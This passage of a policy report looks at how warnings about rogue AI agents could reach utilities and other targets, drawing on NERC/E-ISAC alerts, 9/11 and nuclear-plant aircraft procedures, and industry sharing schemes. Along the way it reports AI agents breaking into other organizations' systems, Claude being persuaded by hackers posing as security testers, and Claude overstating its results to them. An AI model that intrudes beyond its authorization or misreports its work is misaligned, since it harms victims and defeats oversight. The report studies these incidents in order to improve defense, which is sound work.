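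A warning about AI misbehavior may also come without a reliable fix. A lab can retrain the model, but that takes time and may change other behavior, and nobody can inspect the result line by line to confirm that the problem is gone. A filter may catch most cases, but not all. If anyone can download the model, the lab cannot repair the copies already in use. The only reliable advice might be to turn the system off. Security teams have some practice with that, as in October, when hundreds of websites went offline, but those sites had a fix to wait for. A lab might be unable to tell a utility how long to keep its assistant switched off.

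Embargoes exist to keep attackers from learning about a flaw before the fix is ready, so they make little sense once an agent is already attacking somebody. PHP's terms allowed early release if attacks began. A lab that discovers its agent inside another company's systems has already met that condition. If it wants to keep the method private, it can still tell the victim which accounts to close.

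### A proposal for AI flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed adapting the software routine to AI. They use the word "flaw" broadly, so that it covers harmful or unsafe behavior as well as security holes, and they ask for three changes:

- Researchers should submit standard reports that give the system and version, the time, the context, what happened and which policy it violated. For behavior that varies between runs, the report should include material for repeating the test and statistics on how often the problem appears.
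- Labs should run disclosure programs that accept this wider range of problems, and should promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.
- A shared coordination center should pass each report to every lab and company that may have the same flaw.

The statistics help other labs reproduce rare behavior, because a lab that knows to expect three cases in 200 runs will not give up after ten. The coordination center would warn AI companies about such behavior, much as the CERT Coordination Center warned vendors about a Wi-Fi flaw in 2017.

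Parts of this now exist. The FLARE-AI website covers the standard reports and some of the routing, although the user has to pick the recipients. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published a promise of legal protection for AI researchers, which binds only the customers that adopt it. OpenAI opened a reward program for safety problems in March 2026, but attacks that hijack agents qualify only if they work at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but also behavior that appears in 1.5% of runs, which could still mean dozens of cases a day in a widely used product.

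The most practical objection is the volume of reports. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the PHP team published 15 CVEs and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced the program that paid for PHP's audit, acknowledges that maintainers are sorting more reports in the same limited time.

There could be far more reports about AI behavior, since anyone with a chatbot can get a strange answer and send it in. A center that had to read them all would need a quick way to find the few that describe an agent doing harm right now.

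Labs may also disagree with reporters about what counts as a flaw, as OpenAI's handling of the German wiki suggests. Longpre and colleagues' broad definition would cover misalignment as well as security incidents, but a lab would still have to accept it.

Sharing reports widely risks a leak, and because different labs' models often share a weakness, one leak could expose them all. The PHP embargo, which involved close to 100 organizations, failed two days before its planned end, but PHP had a fix ready to publish early. If an AI flaw leaked while labs were still retraining their models, they could respond only with filters and shutdowns. A coordination center could reduce the risk by giving most recipients only the symptoms and the recommended action, and sharing the method only with the few people who need it to build a fix.

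## How the electricity sector receives and answers alerts

CERTs often have to find out who owns a vulnerable machine before they can warn anyone, while an ISAC already has a list of members, who know how to reach it. North America's electric companies have had an ISAC since 1999, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, runs the E-ISAC and also writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the continental United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. As the companies' regulator, NERC can require them to reply to some of its alerts.

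### An information center inside a regulator

More than 1,900 organizations belong to the E-ISAC as members or partners, according to *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), a statement to Congress by the E-ISAC's chief executive. The members include utilities of all sizes and account for more than 85% of the electricity meters in North America. The partners include 22 equipment makers and security companies. Utilities pay no fee to join. NERC funds the E-ISAC from its own budget, which it raises mainly through charges on the companies that supply electricity to customers.

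This gives the E-ISAC steady funding, but it also gives members a reason to report less. A utility that reports a break-in may reveal that it missed a software update or forgot to cancel a former employee's access. Either could violate NERC's security standards, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for a single violation.

NERC therefore keeps the E-ISAC apart from its enforcement staff. In a statement reported by Utility Dive, it said its code of conduct bars E-ISAC staff from passing on information about possible violations and bars compliance staff from asking for it. A firewall separates the two groups' networks. Utility Dive was covering a review by a commission that still thought the structure might be hindering efforts to reduce risk. The commission called this "an obstacle without an obvious solution", because the E-ISAC would probably lose funding and relationships it needs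 if it were removed from NERC.

It's hard to measure how much members hold back, because nobody counts the reports they don't make. A code of conduct helps only if a utility's lawyers trust it when someone wants to report something.

### From one member's report to the others

Suppose a security analyst at a power company notices at two in the morning that a contractor's account is trying to log in to one substation after another. E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) asks members to phone its 24-hour watch team about anything urgent and to use email or the Portal, a members' website, for routine matters. The analyst should call even with incomplete facts and add the rest later. Useful details include the times, the addresses the attempts came from, the systems affected and whether the company has called the police.

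E-ISAC analysts study the report, add context and use the Traffic Light Protocol to decide how widely it may be shared. They remove anything that identifies the reporting company unless it agrees to be named, then post the result on the Portal. Members can also connect their security software to an automatic feed, so the software can start looking for the suspicious addresses without anyone retyping them.

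If the whole industry needs to act at once, the E-ISAC sends an All-Points Bulletin or holds a conference call, often within hours of a major event. A second utility might then find the same contractor's account in its own logs. If the first company reported what it saw, the ISAC can connect signs that would look minor to each company alone.

Some E-ISAC members receive warnings earlier than others. The E-ISAC manages the CRISP program, in which utilities pay to have sensors on their networks and the Department of Energy's laboratories help analyze the data. According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, in October 2022. Microsoft and CISA told the public in May 2023, so participants were warned roughly seven months before the public. CRISP findings also reach other members through the Portal, but Ball doesn't say when they did in this case.

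### Alerts that require a reply

Nobody has to answer an E-ISAC bulletin. NERC separately emails alerts to the companies it regulates. *NERC Alert*, a guide from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, describes three levels of alert.

| Message | Required reply | Timing in a recent case |
|---|---|---|
| E-ISAC bulletin | None | Within hours, for the most urgent |
| Level 1, industry advisory | None | No deadline |
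| Level 2, recommendation to industry | Acknowledge it, then report back | Sent September 2025; acknowledgement due September 16, answers due January 28, 2026 |
| Level 3, essential action | Acknowledge it, then report back | Sent May 4, 2026; acknowledgement due May 11, answers due August 3 |

NERC's board must approve a Level 3 alert before it goes out. NERC's rules also call for it to give its overseer, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, five business days' notice before issuing an alert at any level, except in extraordinary circumstances.

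NERC requires companies to reply to an "essential action" alert, but it does not penalize them solely for ignoring the recommended steps. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a consultancy's summary of the 2025 alert, warns, however, that a company that fails to fix a known problem will have no excuse if it later breaks a mandatory standard.

Only the slow messages require an answer. If the E-ISAC sends an urgent bulletin at night and a utility doesn't reply, the E-ISAC can't tell whether the utility's staff checked their systems and found nothing wrong or nobody opened the message.

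### The data center alert of May 2026

The Level 3 alert in the table was about AI's demand for electricity rather than its behavior. Data centers protect their computers by switching to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. If many do so at once, power stations are suddenly producing more electricity than customers are using, which can destabilize the grid. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand disappeared this way in northern Virginia.

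NERC published a review of that event in January 2025 and sent a Level 2 alert in September. It moved up to Level 3 nearly 22 months after the event in Virginia, explaining that responses to the Level 2 alert showed that demand from data centers and similar users could grow exponentially within four years (NERC, 2026). This was only the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The other two concerned cold weather and the electronics that connect solar, wind and battery plants to the grid, so NERC has never used its strongest alert for a cyberattack.

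NERC sent its alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), to the organizations that plan, own and operate transmission lines, and to those that balance supply and demand or oversee a region's grid. Recipients had a week to acknowledge it and 13 weeks to report what they had done. They had to answer 33 questions about seven recommended actions, according to a briefing from New York's reliability council, *Recent NERC Action on Large Load Report* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis confirms in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) that the actions themselves were optional.

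NERC planned to combine the US answers into an anonymized report for the federal commission, according to EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. All these accounts predate the August deadline, so they don't include a count of replies. An older case suggests how replies can be useful. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network-management software. In April 2021, NERC said that about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities sharing data with it had installed the tainted version. A bulletin could not have produced that useful figure, but it came four months after the break-in became public.

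The data centers didn't have to answer the 2026 alert because NERC had no category of regulated company that covered them. In May it was still taking comments on a proposal to create one, so it had to question grid companies about their customers' equipment. Likewise, if a lab's agent got into a utility, NERC couldn't require the lab to acknowledge an alert.

### One hour to report an attack

Utilities have much less time when somebody attacks their own systems. Under CIP-008, one of NERC's security standards, a utility must notify the E-ISAC, and also CISA if it is in the US, within one hour of determining that an attacker has compromised or disrupted an important grid control system. It has until the end of the next day to report an attempted compromise, and new details must follow within seven days. The Department of Energy separately requires a report within an hour if a cyberattack interrupts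 operations, and within six hours if it could affect reliability.

These deadlines are short compared with the 15 days California gives labs, but the hour starts only once the utility has classified the incident. A rule like this would not have helped at OpenAI on June 27, because on-call staff didn't recognize the alert as serious.

The rules also leave out many small companies. NERC said in comments to CISA on a proposed national reporting rule that its requirements apply to "certain" owners and operators in the sector. CIP-008 covers systems that matter to the high-voltage grid, so it may not apply to a town utility that only delivers power to local homes.

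### What GridEx found

The E-ISAC has run GridEx, an exercise in which utilities practice for a coordinated attack, every two years since 2011. "We actually do try to break the grid," Manny Cancel, then the E-ISAC's head, told ASIS International (2024). The most recent exercise, GridEx VIII, took place on November 18 and 19, 2025. SecurityWeek reported that more than 370 organizations took part, up from about 250 in 2023.

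NERC published the lessons on March 2, 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. The clearest finding on communication came from a scenario, described by Utility Dive, in which several drones attacked equipment at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Participants said government agencies gave them differing guidance about which laws applied and which detection equipment they could use. Utilities are also reluctant to interfere with a drone in flight, because federal law treats it like any other aircraft. A NERC spokesperson said utilities can deal with a drone only after it lands, "which is often too late".

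A utility could therefore receive an accurate, prompt and convincing warning about an approaching drone and still have few lawful ways to respond. The same might happen with AI if a utility's contract forbids it to cut off a supplier's agent without notice, so contracts are worth checking for such terms before an emergency.

Grid operators have sturdy backups for voice calls, but the 2023 exercise's scenario for senior executives overwhelmed those backups, according to the American Public Power Association. NERC promised to strengthen the hotline between the organizations that oversee each region's grid, and the E-ISAC agreed to look into a shared directory of satellite phone numbers.

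In September 2026, the Department of Energy and the E-ISAC invited utilities to a communications drill. The department's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) asks each participant to reach at least two other organizations over backup systems at an agreed time. The drill has no scenario to discuss and should take about 15 minutes on average. Since the department considers such a basic test worth a month-long campaign, a fair number of utilities have probably never tried their backup equipment with anyone outside the company.

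### Small utilities, and too much to read

The United States has close to 3,000 electric utilities, most of them small. The E-ISAC's 1,900 organizations include Canadian companies and partners that aren't utilities, so many small American utilities must be outside it. The E-ISAC made it easier for small utilities to take part in its GridEx drill in 2025, and 77 customer-owned electric cooperatives joined, up from 35 in 2023, according to NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill*. Most of the country's roughly 900 cooperatives still did not take part.

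Members may not read a bulletin in time. A small utility may have an operator on duty all night but only one security employee, who works office hours and has other IT duties. The automatic feed helps only companies with software that can receive it. For the smallest members, a phone call to the control room is probably the only warning that would work at night.

In February 2026 a group of large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to improve coordination and prepare for a major crisis. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) links the launch to some operators' loss of faith in the federal government's ability to help. The alliance could speed up warnings among its members, but a rural cooperative would gain little unless the alliance passed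 those warnings on.

Overload is harder to document. The E-ISAC invites reports of anything suspicious or unusual, which is the right policy for catching an attack early but also produces a lot of material to sort. Its guide quotes several members who find the results timely and useful, but the E-ISAC chose those testimonials. Bulletins can also be too vague to use, sometimes because the sender has removed details to protect a source. For example, an operator who reads only that foreign hackers may be interested in the grid doesn't know which systems to switch off.

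AI-written reports could make both problems worse. A model can turn a few log entries into a polished threat report in seconds, so polish is no longer a sign that an analyst spent time on the evidence. If the model invents an address and two other companies repeat it, the three reports look like independent sightings. An ISAC could limit the damage by attaching the original log entries to each report and marking which claims a person has checked.

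Some ISACs think they can handle AI threats without a new organization. When the US government proposed a separate ISAC for AI, the technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, replied in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that each sector's own center knows best what its members need. IT-ISAC has an interest in saying so, but the claim is true to some extent of the electricity sector, because an outsider would not know which systems a utility can safely turn off. The argument is weaker where it treats AI as "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal". No attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a bulletin about a hacking group's habits would not have described them.

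### A warning a control room could use

Control room operators keep supply and demand in balance from minute to minute. They can't turn off software on a vague suspicion, because losing it might cause the outage that the warning was meant to prevent. A usable message about an AI agent might read like this:

> Since 01:40 Eastern, an AI repair-scheduling agent has been changing alarm settings at two utilities through the account "sched-agent". If you have this account, disable it at your remote gateway now. You will lose automatic repair scheduling. Leave your control system running. Undo any alarm changes made since 01:40. The agent's maker is trying to stop it but can't yet confirm that it has. To verify this message, call the E-ISAC watch desk on the number you already have. We will send the next update at 03:00. You may share this with the agent's supplier.

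The operator needs to know whether the warning applies, what to disable and what the consequences will be. The operator also needs the time of the next update, to avoid having to guess how long to manage without the agent. The message leaves out which model the agent runs on, how it went wrong and who is to blame. Technical details can go to the security staff separately, in machine-readable form.

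The lab should probably send the message both directly and through the E-ISAC, because utilities already know its watch desk. The E-ISAC can't order anyone to act, but each region's reliability coordinator, the organization that oversees that part of the grid, can. Utilities must follow the coordinator's operating instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. If an agent threatened the power supply itself, the E-ISAC could brief the coordinator, which could then give the order.

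NERC's standards also require grid operators to confirm spoken operating instructions. The person receiving the instruction repeats it back, and the person giving it confirms that the repetition is right. A lab or the E-ISAC could do the same on an ordinary phone call in about a minute, whereas NERC allows a week for acknowledging its most serious alerts.

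## How an aircraft threat reaches a nuclear power plant

A nuclear power plant might have only minutes' warning before a hijacked airliner hits it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, therefore requires each one to plan its staff's response in advance. The rule dates from 2009, but the problem became obvious on September 11, 2001, when the military had nine minutes' notice of one hijacked airliner and none of the other three.

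### Four flights on September 11

In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran air traffic control, and NORAD, a joint US and Canadian military command, defended the airspace. A controller who suspected a hijacking was supposed to tell a supervisor, whose managers would pass the report up to FAA headquarters. A coordinator there would call the Pentagon's command center, which would ask the defense secretary's office for approval before any order went to fighter pilots.

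*We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, lists the assumptions behind this procedure: the hijacked plane would stay easy to find, there would be time to go through the chain of command, and the hijackers would not want to crash. The fighters were meant only to follow the plane from five miles behind.

| Flight | Likely takeover | First call to air defense | Crash | Notice | Main reason for the delay |
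|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 or soon after | 8:38 | 8:46 | 9 minutes | Controllers took about 10 minutes to recognize a hijacking, and FAA headquarters did not ask for fighters |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None | Its controller was busy searching for American 11 |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | 9:34, as a missing plane | 9:37 | None of the hijacking | Controllers lost it on radar and thought it had crashed |
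| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None | FAA headquarters had not decided whether to call the military |

The military got nine minutes of warning because air traffic controllers in Boston bypassed the procedure. They heard a hijacker's voice on the radio just before 8:25, and word reached FAA headquarters by 8:32. At 8:34 the controllers began trying to contact the military themselves. One place they tried, an air base in Atlantic City, no longer kept fighters ready. When they reached NORAD's northeast sector, somebody there asked whether this was real or an exercise.

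The sector then didn't know where to send its fighters because the hijackers had switched off the plane's transponder, which tells controllers an aircraft's identity and altitude. The fighters took off at 8:53, more than six minutes after the crash.

A New York controller handling American 11 was also responsible for United 175, and took about four minutes to notice that United 175's transponder code had changed. At about 8:55 a manager tried to tell the FAA's regional managers there might be a second hijacking. They were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably the first one, and refused to be disturbed.

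The controller following American 77 had not heard about the other hijackings and thought the plane had probably crashed when it vanished. The radar software did not display it for eight minutes, and staff then searched to the west while it flew east. NORAD's northeast sector learned that the plane was missing only because it had called Washington controllers to ask about American 11, which the FAA had wrongly reported as still flying. Fighters had already taken off from Virginia in response to that false report, but they headed out over the ocean because of a misunderstanding about their flight plan. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

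FAA headquarters knew by 9:34 that United 93 had been hijacked, 29 minutes before it crashed. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base. The FAA's national command center told the controllers that people well above them had to make that decision. The command center raised the question again at 9:49, and someone at headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room."

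By then the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each set up a conference call. None of the three calls included the right people from both the FAA and the military until at least 10:00.

A warning reached the crew of United 93 before the hijackers attacked. At 9:19 Ed Ballinger, a United Airlines dispatcher, began texting the 16 transcontinental flights he was responsible for, telling pilots to beware of cockpit intrusions because two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center. The message reached United 93's cockpit at 9:24. The captain, apparently puzzled, asked Ballinger at 9:26 to confirm it, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28. The captain had four minutes to act on an accurate warning from his own airline, but there was probably no agreed action for him to take.

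Ballinger acted on his own initiative. Boston controllers had asked the FAA's command center at 9:07 to tell all aircraft to secure their cockpits, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the center did so. Several FAA officials said afterwards that warning pilots was the airlines' job.

### A conference line that never closes

Before the attacks, the FAA had to telephone NORAD about a possible hijacking. Afterwards, CBS News reported, NORAD had someone listening for signs of trouble. The FAA now runs and records a permanent conference call, the Domestic Events Network. According to the FAA's *Section 4. Supplemental Duties*, part of its instructions to air traffic staff, every regional control center in the United States and every air traffic facility around Washington takes part. Others join when the president is traveling nearby or when the FAA tells them to. Facilities not on the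 line can call in on a toll-free number. More than 100 agencies are connected, according to Flying's *Security in the NAS*.

The instructions describe the principle as "a need to share versus a need to know", and the line does not carry classified information. A manager in New York could now report a second hijacking to the military and FAA headquarters at the same time, and nobody in Boston would have to search for an air base's phone number.

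Agencies can share a line and still not have settled who makes the decision. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2005 that gaps remained in the agencies' joint response to aircraft entering restricted airspace. The FAA had counted about 3,400 such violations between September 12, 2001 and the end of 2004, nearly three a day. Most were by private and other non-airline pilots, some of whom were avoiding bad weather or didn't know about a new restriction. So the people on the line get plenty of practice, but nearly all of it is with harmless flights.

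### What a plant must have ready

The NRC tightened plant security through a series of orders after September 11. It also told plants to improve how they notified it of security events and suspicious activity (NRC 2009, preamble to the final rule). The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements; Supplemental Proposed Rule* (2008) introduced the aircraft procedures, which became section 50.54(hh)(1) of its regulations in 2009.

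The rule in force in June 2026 lists seven subjects that a plant's procedures must cover and exempts plants that have closed permanently, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The NRC gives detailed advice in Regulatory Guide 1.214, which it keeps from the public for security reasons. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2024) found no problems with the guide and left it unchanged.

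The fullest public account is the NRC's *Inspection of Procedures and Processes for Responding to Potential Aircraft Threats* (2012), which describes what inspectors should look for at each step.

The plant first checks that the call is real. The FAA, NORAD, the police or the NRC may call first, but the plant should confirm the threat with the NRC's headquarters operations center, so it needs to be able to recognize only one organization, whoever calls. The preferred method is an authentication code, which the control room keeps within easy reach but hidden from anyone who doesn't need it. Alternatively, staff can keep the caller on the line and call the operations center on another phone.

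Staff then stay in contact with whoever is supplying the information. The NRC expects them to get updates on the aircraft, not just keep a line open, because the plant needs those updates to decide whether to stop, continue or speed up its preparations. Staff may end their calls with the FAA or the police once the operations center is giving them the same information. They should restore contact as soon as they can if the aircraft hits, or within five minutes if the expected impact time passes and nothing happens.

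Meanwhile, someone reads a prepared announcement over the loudspeakers, telling workers what the threat is, when it may arrive, and whether to leave or take shelter. The announcement also includes instructions for particular teams. The plant calls outside organizations, such as fire departments, from a list with a main and a backup contact for each, and keeps them updated.

Plant security guards have no authority to shoot down an aircraft, according to an NRC fact sheet on drones, so the remaining steps are meant to limit damage. Operators take the measures they chose beforehand for that type of threat. Some preparations can be part of the daily routine, so there is less to do after a call. Each plant also studies which lights would help a pilot pick it out. Ideally, staff can turn those off from one place; otherwise, they follow a planned route from switch to switch.

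The plant moves the people and equipment most needed after a crash away from the main buildings, so that one impact doesn't destroy both the reactor's systems and the fire crew. Guards prepare to let essential staff and rescuers in quickly. Finally, the plant calls in off-duty specialists, who gather outside the area most likely to be hit.

### Matching actions to the time left

Each plant has what the NRC calls a decision-making tool for protecting workers, based on the plant's own estimate of how long people need to leave the protected area. Suppose a plant needs 12 minutes. The announcement would tell people to leave if the aircraft is 20 minutes away, and to take shelter if it is eight minutes away. Because somebody weighed the danger months earlier, the shift supervisor doesn't have to do it under pressure.

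The NRC does not publish the time limits in its guide, but the industry's standard scheme for classifying emergencies has a limit of its own. A confirmed NRC warning about an aircraft puts a plant in the lowest of four emergency classes, and the plant moves up to the next class if the aircraft is within 30 minutes of the site. An aircraft flying at about 530 miles an hour, the speed at which American 77 hit the Pentagon, covers about 265 miles in that time.

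The NRC told inspectors to walk through the lighting procedure and check that the people responsible could complete it before the aircraft was due. Inspectors also had to check that those people had no other duty at the same time, a conflict that is easy to miss in a written plan.

### Inspections, alarms and pending changes

Inspectors had until the end of June 2014 to visit the operating plants. The NRC wanted them to watch a tabletop or control room simulator exercise in which its own operations officers supplied realistic reports of an approaching aircraft. Plants could decline the exercise, in which case the inspectors would interview staff and walk through the site.

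The results went into restricted reports, so outsiders can't tell how many plants agreed to an exercise or how they did. Secrecy makes sense for a list of weaknesses at nuclear plants, but the public evidence is therefore mostly about how well the system is designed, with little about how well it works in practice.

An early public alarm came on October 17, 2001, when the authorities received a threat against the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They closed nearby airports for several hours before concluding that the threat was not credible. This was years before the rule, so it is weak evidence of how the present procedures would work.

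The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under a 2025 order from President Trump. In June it proposed simpler security requirements, including those on notifying it of events (NRC, 2026), and in July it proposed more flexible emergency planning for plants (NRC, 2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives January and February 2027 as the expected dates for the final versions. Either rule could affect the aircraft procedures.

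So far the NRC has kept them. It included the same list in its eCFR licensing rules for new reactor types, completed in March 2026. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) did set an expiry date, which the agency can extend, for a separate requirement that designers of new reactors study the effects of an airliner crash. One reason the agency gave was that stronger cockpit doors and better airport security have made such an attack much less likely.

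### How much of this would work for AI

An aircraft has a position and a speed, so the NRC can work out which plants it might reach and roughly when. An AI agent may be running on machines in several countries and can attack any organization it can connect to. Hugging Face at first couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. Air defense staff had a similar problem on September 11 once the transponders were off. They knew American 11 had been hijacked, but that didn't help the fighter pilots without the plane's location.

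Having one organization confirm every warning doesn't require knowing where the threat is, so it should work for AI. Electric companies already have the E-ISAC's watch desk, which could do this. A lab, a cloud host or another utility could make the first call, and the recipient would check with the desk. The desk must be able to confirm a warning without permission from above, or it will become a bottleneck, as FAA headquarters was.

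Authentication codes would also be cheap to copy. They prove only who is calling, though. The false report about American 11 came from real FAA staff, and a code would have made it more convincing. (Forged and mistaken AI warnings raise further problems.)

An aircraft threat is usually over within hours, but an AI incident can last for days, as OpenAI's did in July. Nobody can stay on the phone that long, so the two sides would have to replace continuous contact with updates at agreed times. The NRC's five-minute rule is worth keeping in some form, so that each side knows when silence has become a bad sign.

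A standing conference line for labs, cloud hosts and the sector centers might be even more useful, because it could have connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations days earlier. But most participants in the FAA's line are public agencies with no customers to lose, while labs compete with one another and their lawyers would worry about what staff might say on a recorded call. Labs would probably share more if the line carried only technical details such as addresses and account names.

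Counting down the minutes won't work, because an agent has no arrival time. A utility could tie its actions to how close the agent has come instead. A water utility's plan might look like this:

| What the utility knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| An agent has attacked other organizations, with no sign of it here | Search the logs for the accounts and addresses in the warning; call in someone who can run the pumps by hand |
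| The agent has a working account here | Disable the account and book repairs by hand |
| The agent has changed pump or alarm settings | Cut outside connections, run the pumps by hand and restore the old settings |

This keeps the main advantage of the nuclear procedures, which is that the person on duty doesn't have to invent a response. It also puts the least disruptive steps first, so the utility can act on a warning that may be wrong.

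The sender still has to decide whom to warn. Ballinger didn't know which of his flights was in danger, so he wrote to all 16. A lab could likewise warn every customer that runs the same agent. That warning would not reach victims who aren't customers, and being a customer was not why OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face.

A legal duty on recipients to be ready would be harder to enforce. The NRC budgeted 45 hours to inspect and report on each site, or fewer than 3,000 hours for the roughly 65 sites at the time. Inspecting the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States the same way would take more than 1,000 people a full year. A regulator could require every system to have a written plan and inspect a sample, starting with the largest.

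The nuclear rule also specifies only what a plant must have ready "if the licensee is notified", and leaves it to others to notify the plant. That works for aircraft because the FAA, NORAD and the NRC are public agencies whose job includes passing on such threats. A water utility could have an excellent plan for AI warnings and never use it, because the lab that spotted the danger had no duty to warn the utility.

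## How AI companies warn one another

Labs have sometimes warned other organizations when no law required it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a hacking group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It concluded that the group worked for the Chinese state.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

The hackers chose the targets and left an estimated 80 to 90% of the technical work to Claude, which they persuaded to help by posing as security testers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them.

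Investigators took ten days to map the campaign. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, though it didn't publish how many, and informed the authorities. It also notified "affected entities as appropriate", but it is unclear whether that included the targets that had kept the hackers out. Those targets would have had good reason to want a warning, since a state hacking group that fails once may well try again.

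Claude's own records didn't reliably show who needed a warning, because Claude often exaggerated its results to the hackers. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work. Somebody had to check whether each break-in logged as successful had actually happened.

Anthropic wrote that it had notified "industry partners", but it didn't name them or say when it had done so. It is therefore unknown whether any other lab heard about the campaign before Anthropic published its account in November, about two months after detecting it. An early warning could have helped other labs, because hackers who lose their Claude accounts can open new ones with a competitor, where Anthropic can't see what they do.

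The published account was also hard for defenders to use. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file names that a company can look for in its own records. Google's warning about Drift a few months earlier had listed 20 addresses. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about the omission but thought existing security products would probably catch the hackers' tools, most of which were freely available. Anthropic may have given similar details to the targets privately, but a company it hadn't identified as a target couldn't check whether it was one.

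### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic already had a private channel to some of its largest competitors. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose other members are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers:

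- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats to models, including who may be attacking them and how
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

The agreement is voluntary, and members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum has not published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether it sets any deadlines or what happens to a member that stays silent.

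The evidence that members use the agreement is mostly general. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its restrictions. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported more specifically in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese companies, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

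Nothing public indicates that members used the agreement to share any of the warnings of July and August 2026. Anthropic started searching its records because of OpenAI's public announcement, and OpenAI learned of its next incident from Irregular. Members may have talked privately, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI first found out through the Forum's channel.

The Forum didn't design the agreement for emergencies. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes the continuing exchange of lessons between companies from containing an incident, which it leaves mainly to the affected lab's own teams. Members may use shared information to improve their incident plans. A list of known jailbreaks can help with that, but Hugging Face, which isn't a member, couldn't have used one to find out whose agents were in its servers.

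### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a channel designed for incidents like Hugging Face's. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face as one of the drafters, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft rules. Members would have to report an AI system that enters someone else's systems without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't be. They would also report some near misses and preserve the evidence.

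| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Six large AI companies | Labs, cloud hosts, researchers, infrastructure operators and others |
| What they share | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and some near misses |
| Whether sharing is mandatory | No | Yes, for organizations that join |
| Warning to victims | None described | As soon as possible |
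| Other deadlines | None published | Confidential report to SAFE in four business days, public report in 30 days where appropriate, update on repairs in 90 days |
| Status | In use | Proposal |

SAFE does not appear to be operating yet. The August document was a request for comments, and companies had nowhere to send a report.

The draft rules would still have made a difference in some of the summer's cases. Google learned of its model's three break-ins at the end of July but didn't disclose them until September 18. SAFE would normally have required a public account around the end of August, because it makes unauthorized access reportable whatever the model intended. The draft also rules out the excuse that everyone thought the target was simulated, as they had in Irregular's tests.

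Members would have to warn victims "as soon as possible", but the draft sets no time limit for this. Its first firm deadline is four days, for the confidential report to SAFE. Anthropic took three days to notify the victims of its tests. A slower lab could report to SAFE on time and argue that it was still working out how to reach the victim.

Near misses may be the most useful incidents for companies to share. In Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that nobody publishes an account of an agent that tests a boundary and fails, although other companies running similar agents need to know about it. If OpenAI had told other labs about the agents scanning its network on June 27, one of them might have asked why the test was still running.

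SAFE depends on labs joining, and none of the five drafters named by the Linux Foundation belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. SAFE also offers no legal protection to a company that reports its own mistakes. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but companies that don't object to a draft may still not intend to sign it.

### Why companies hold back

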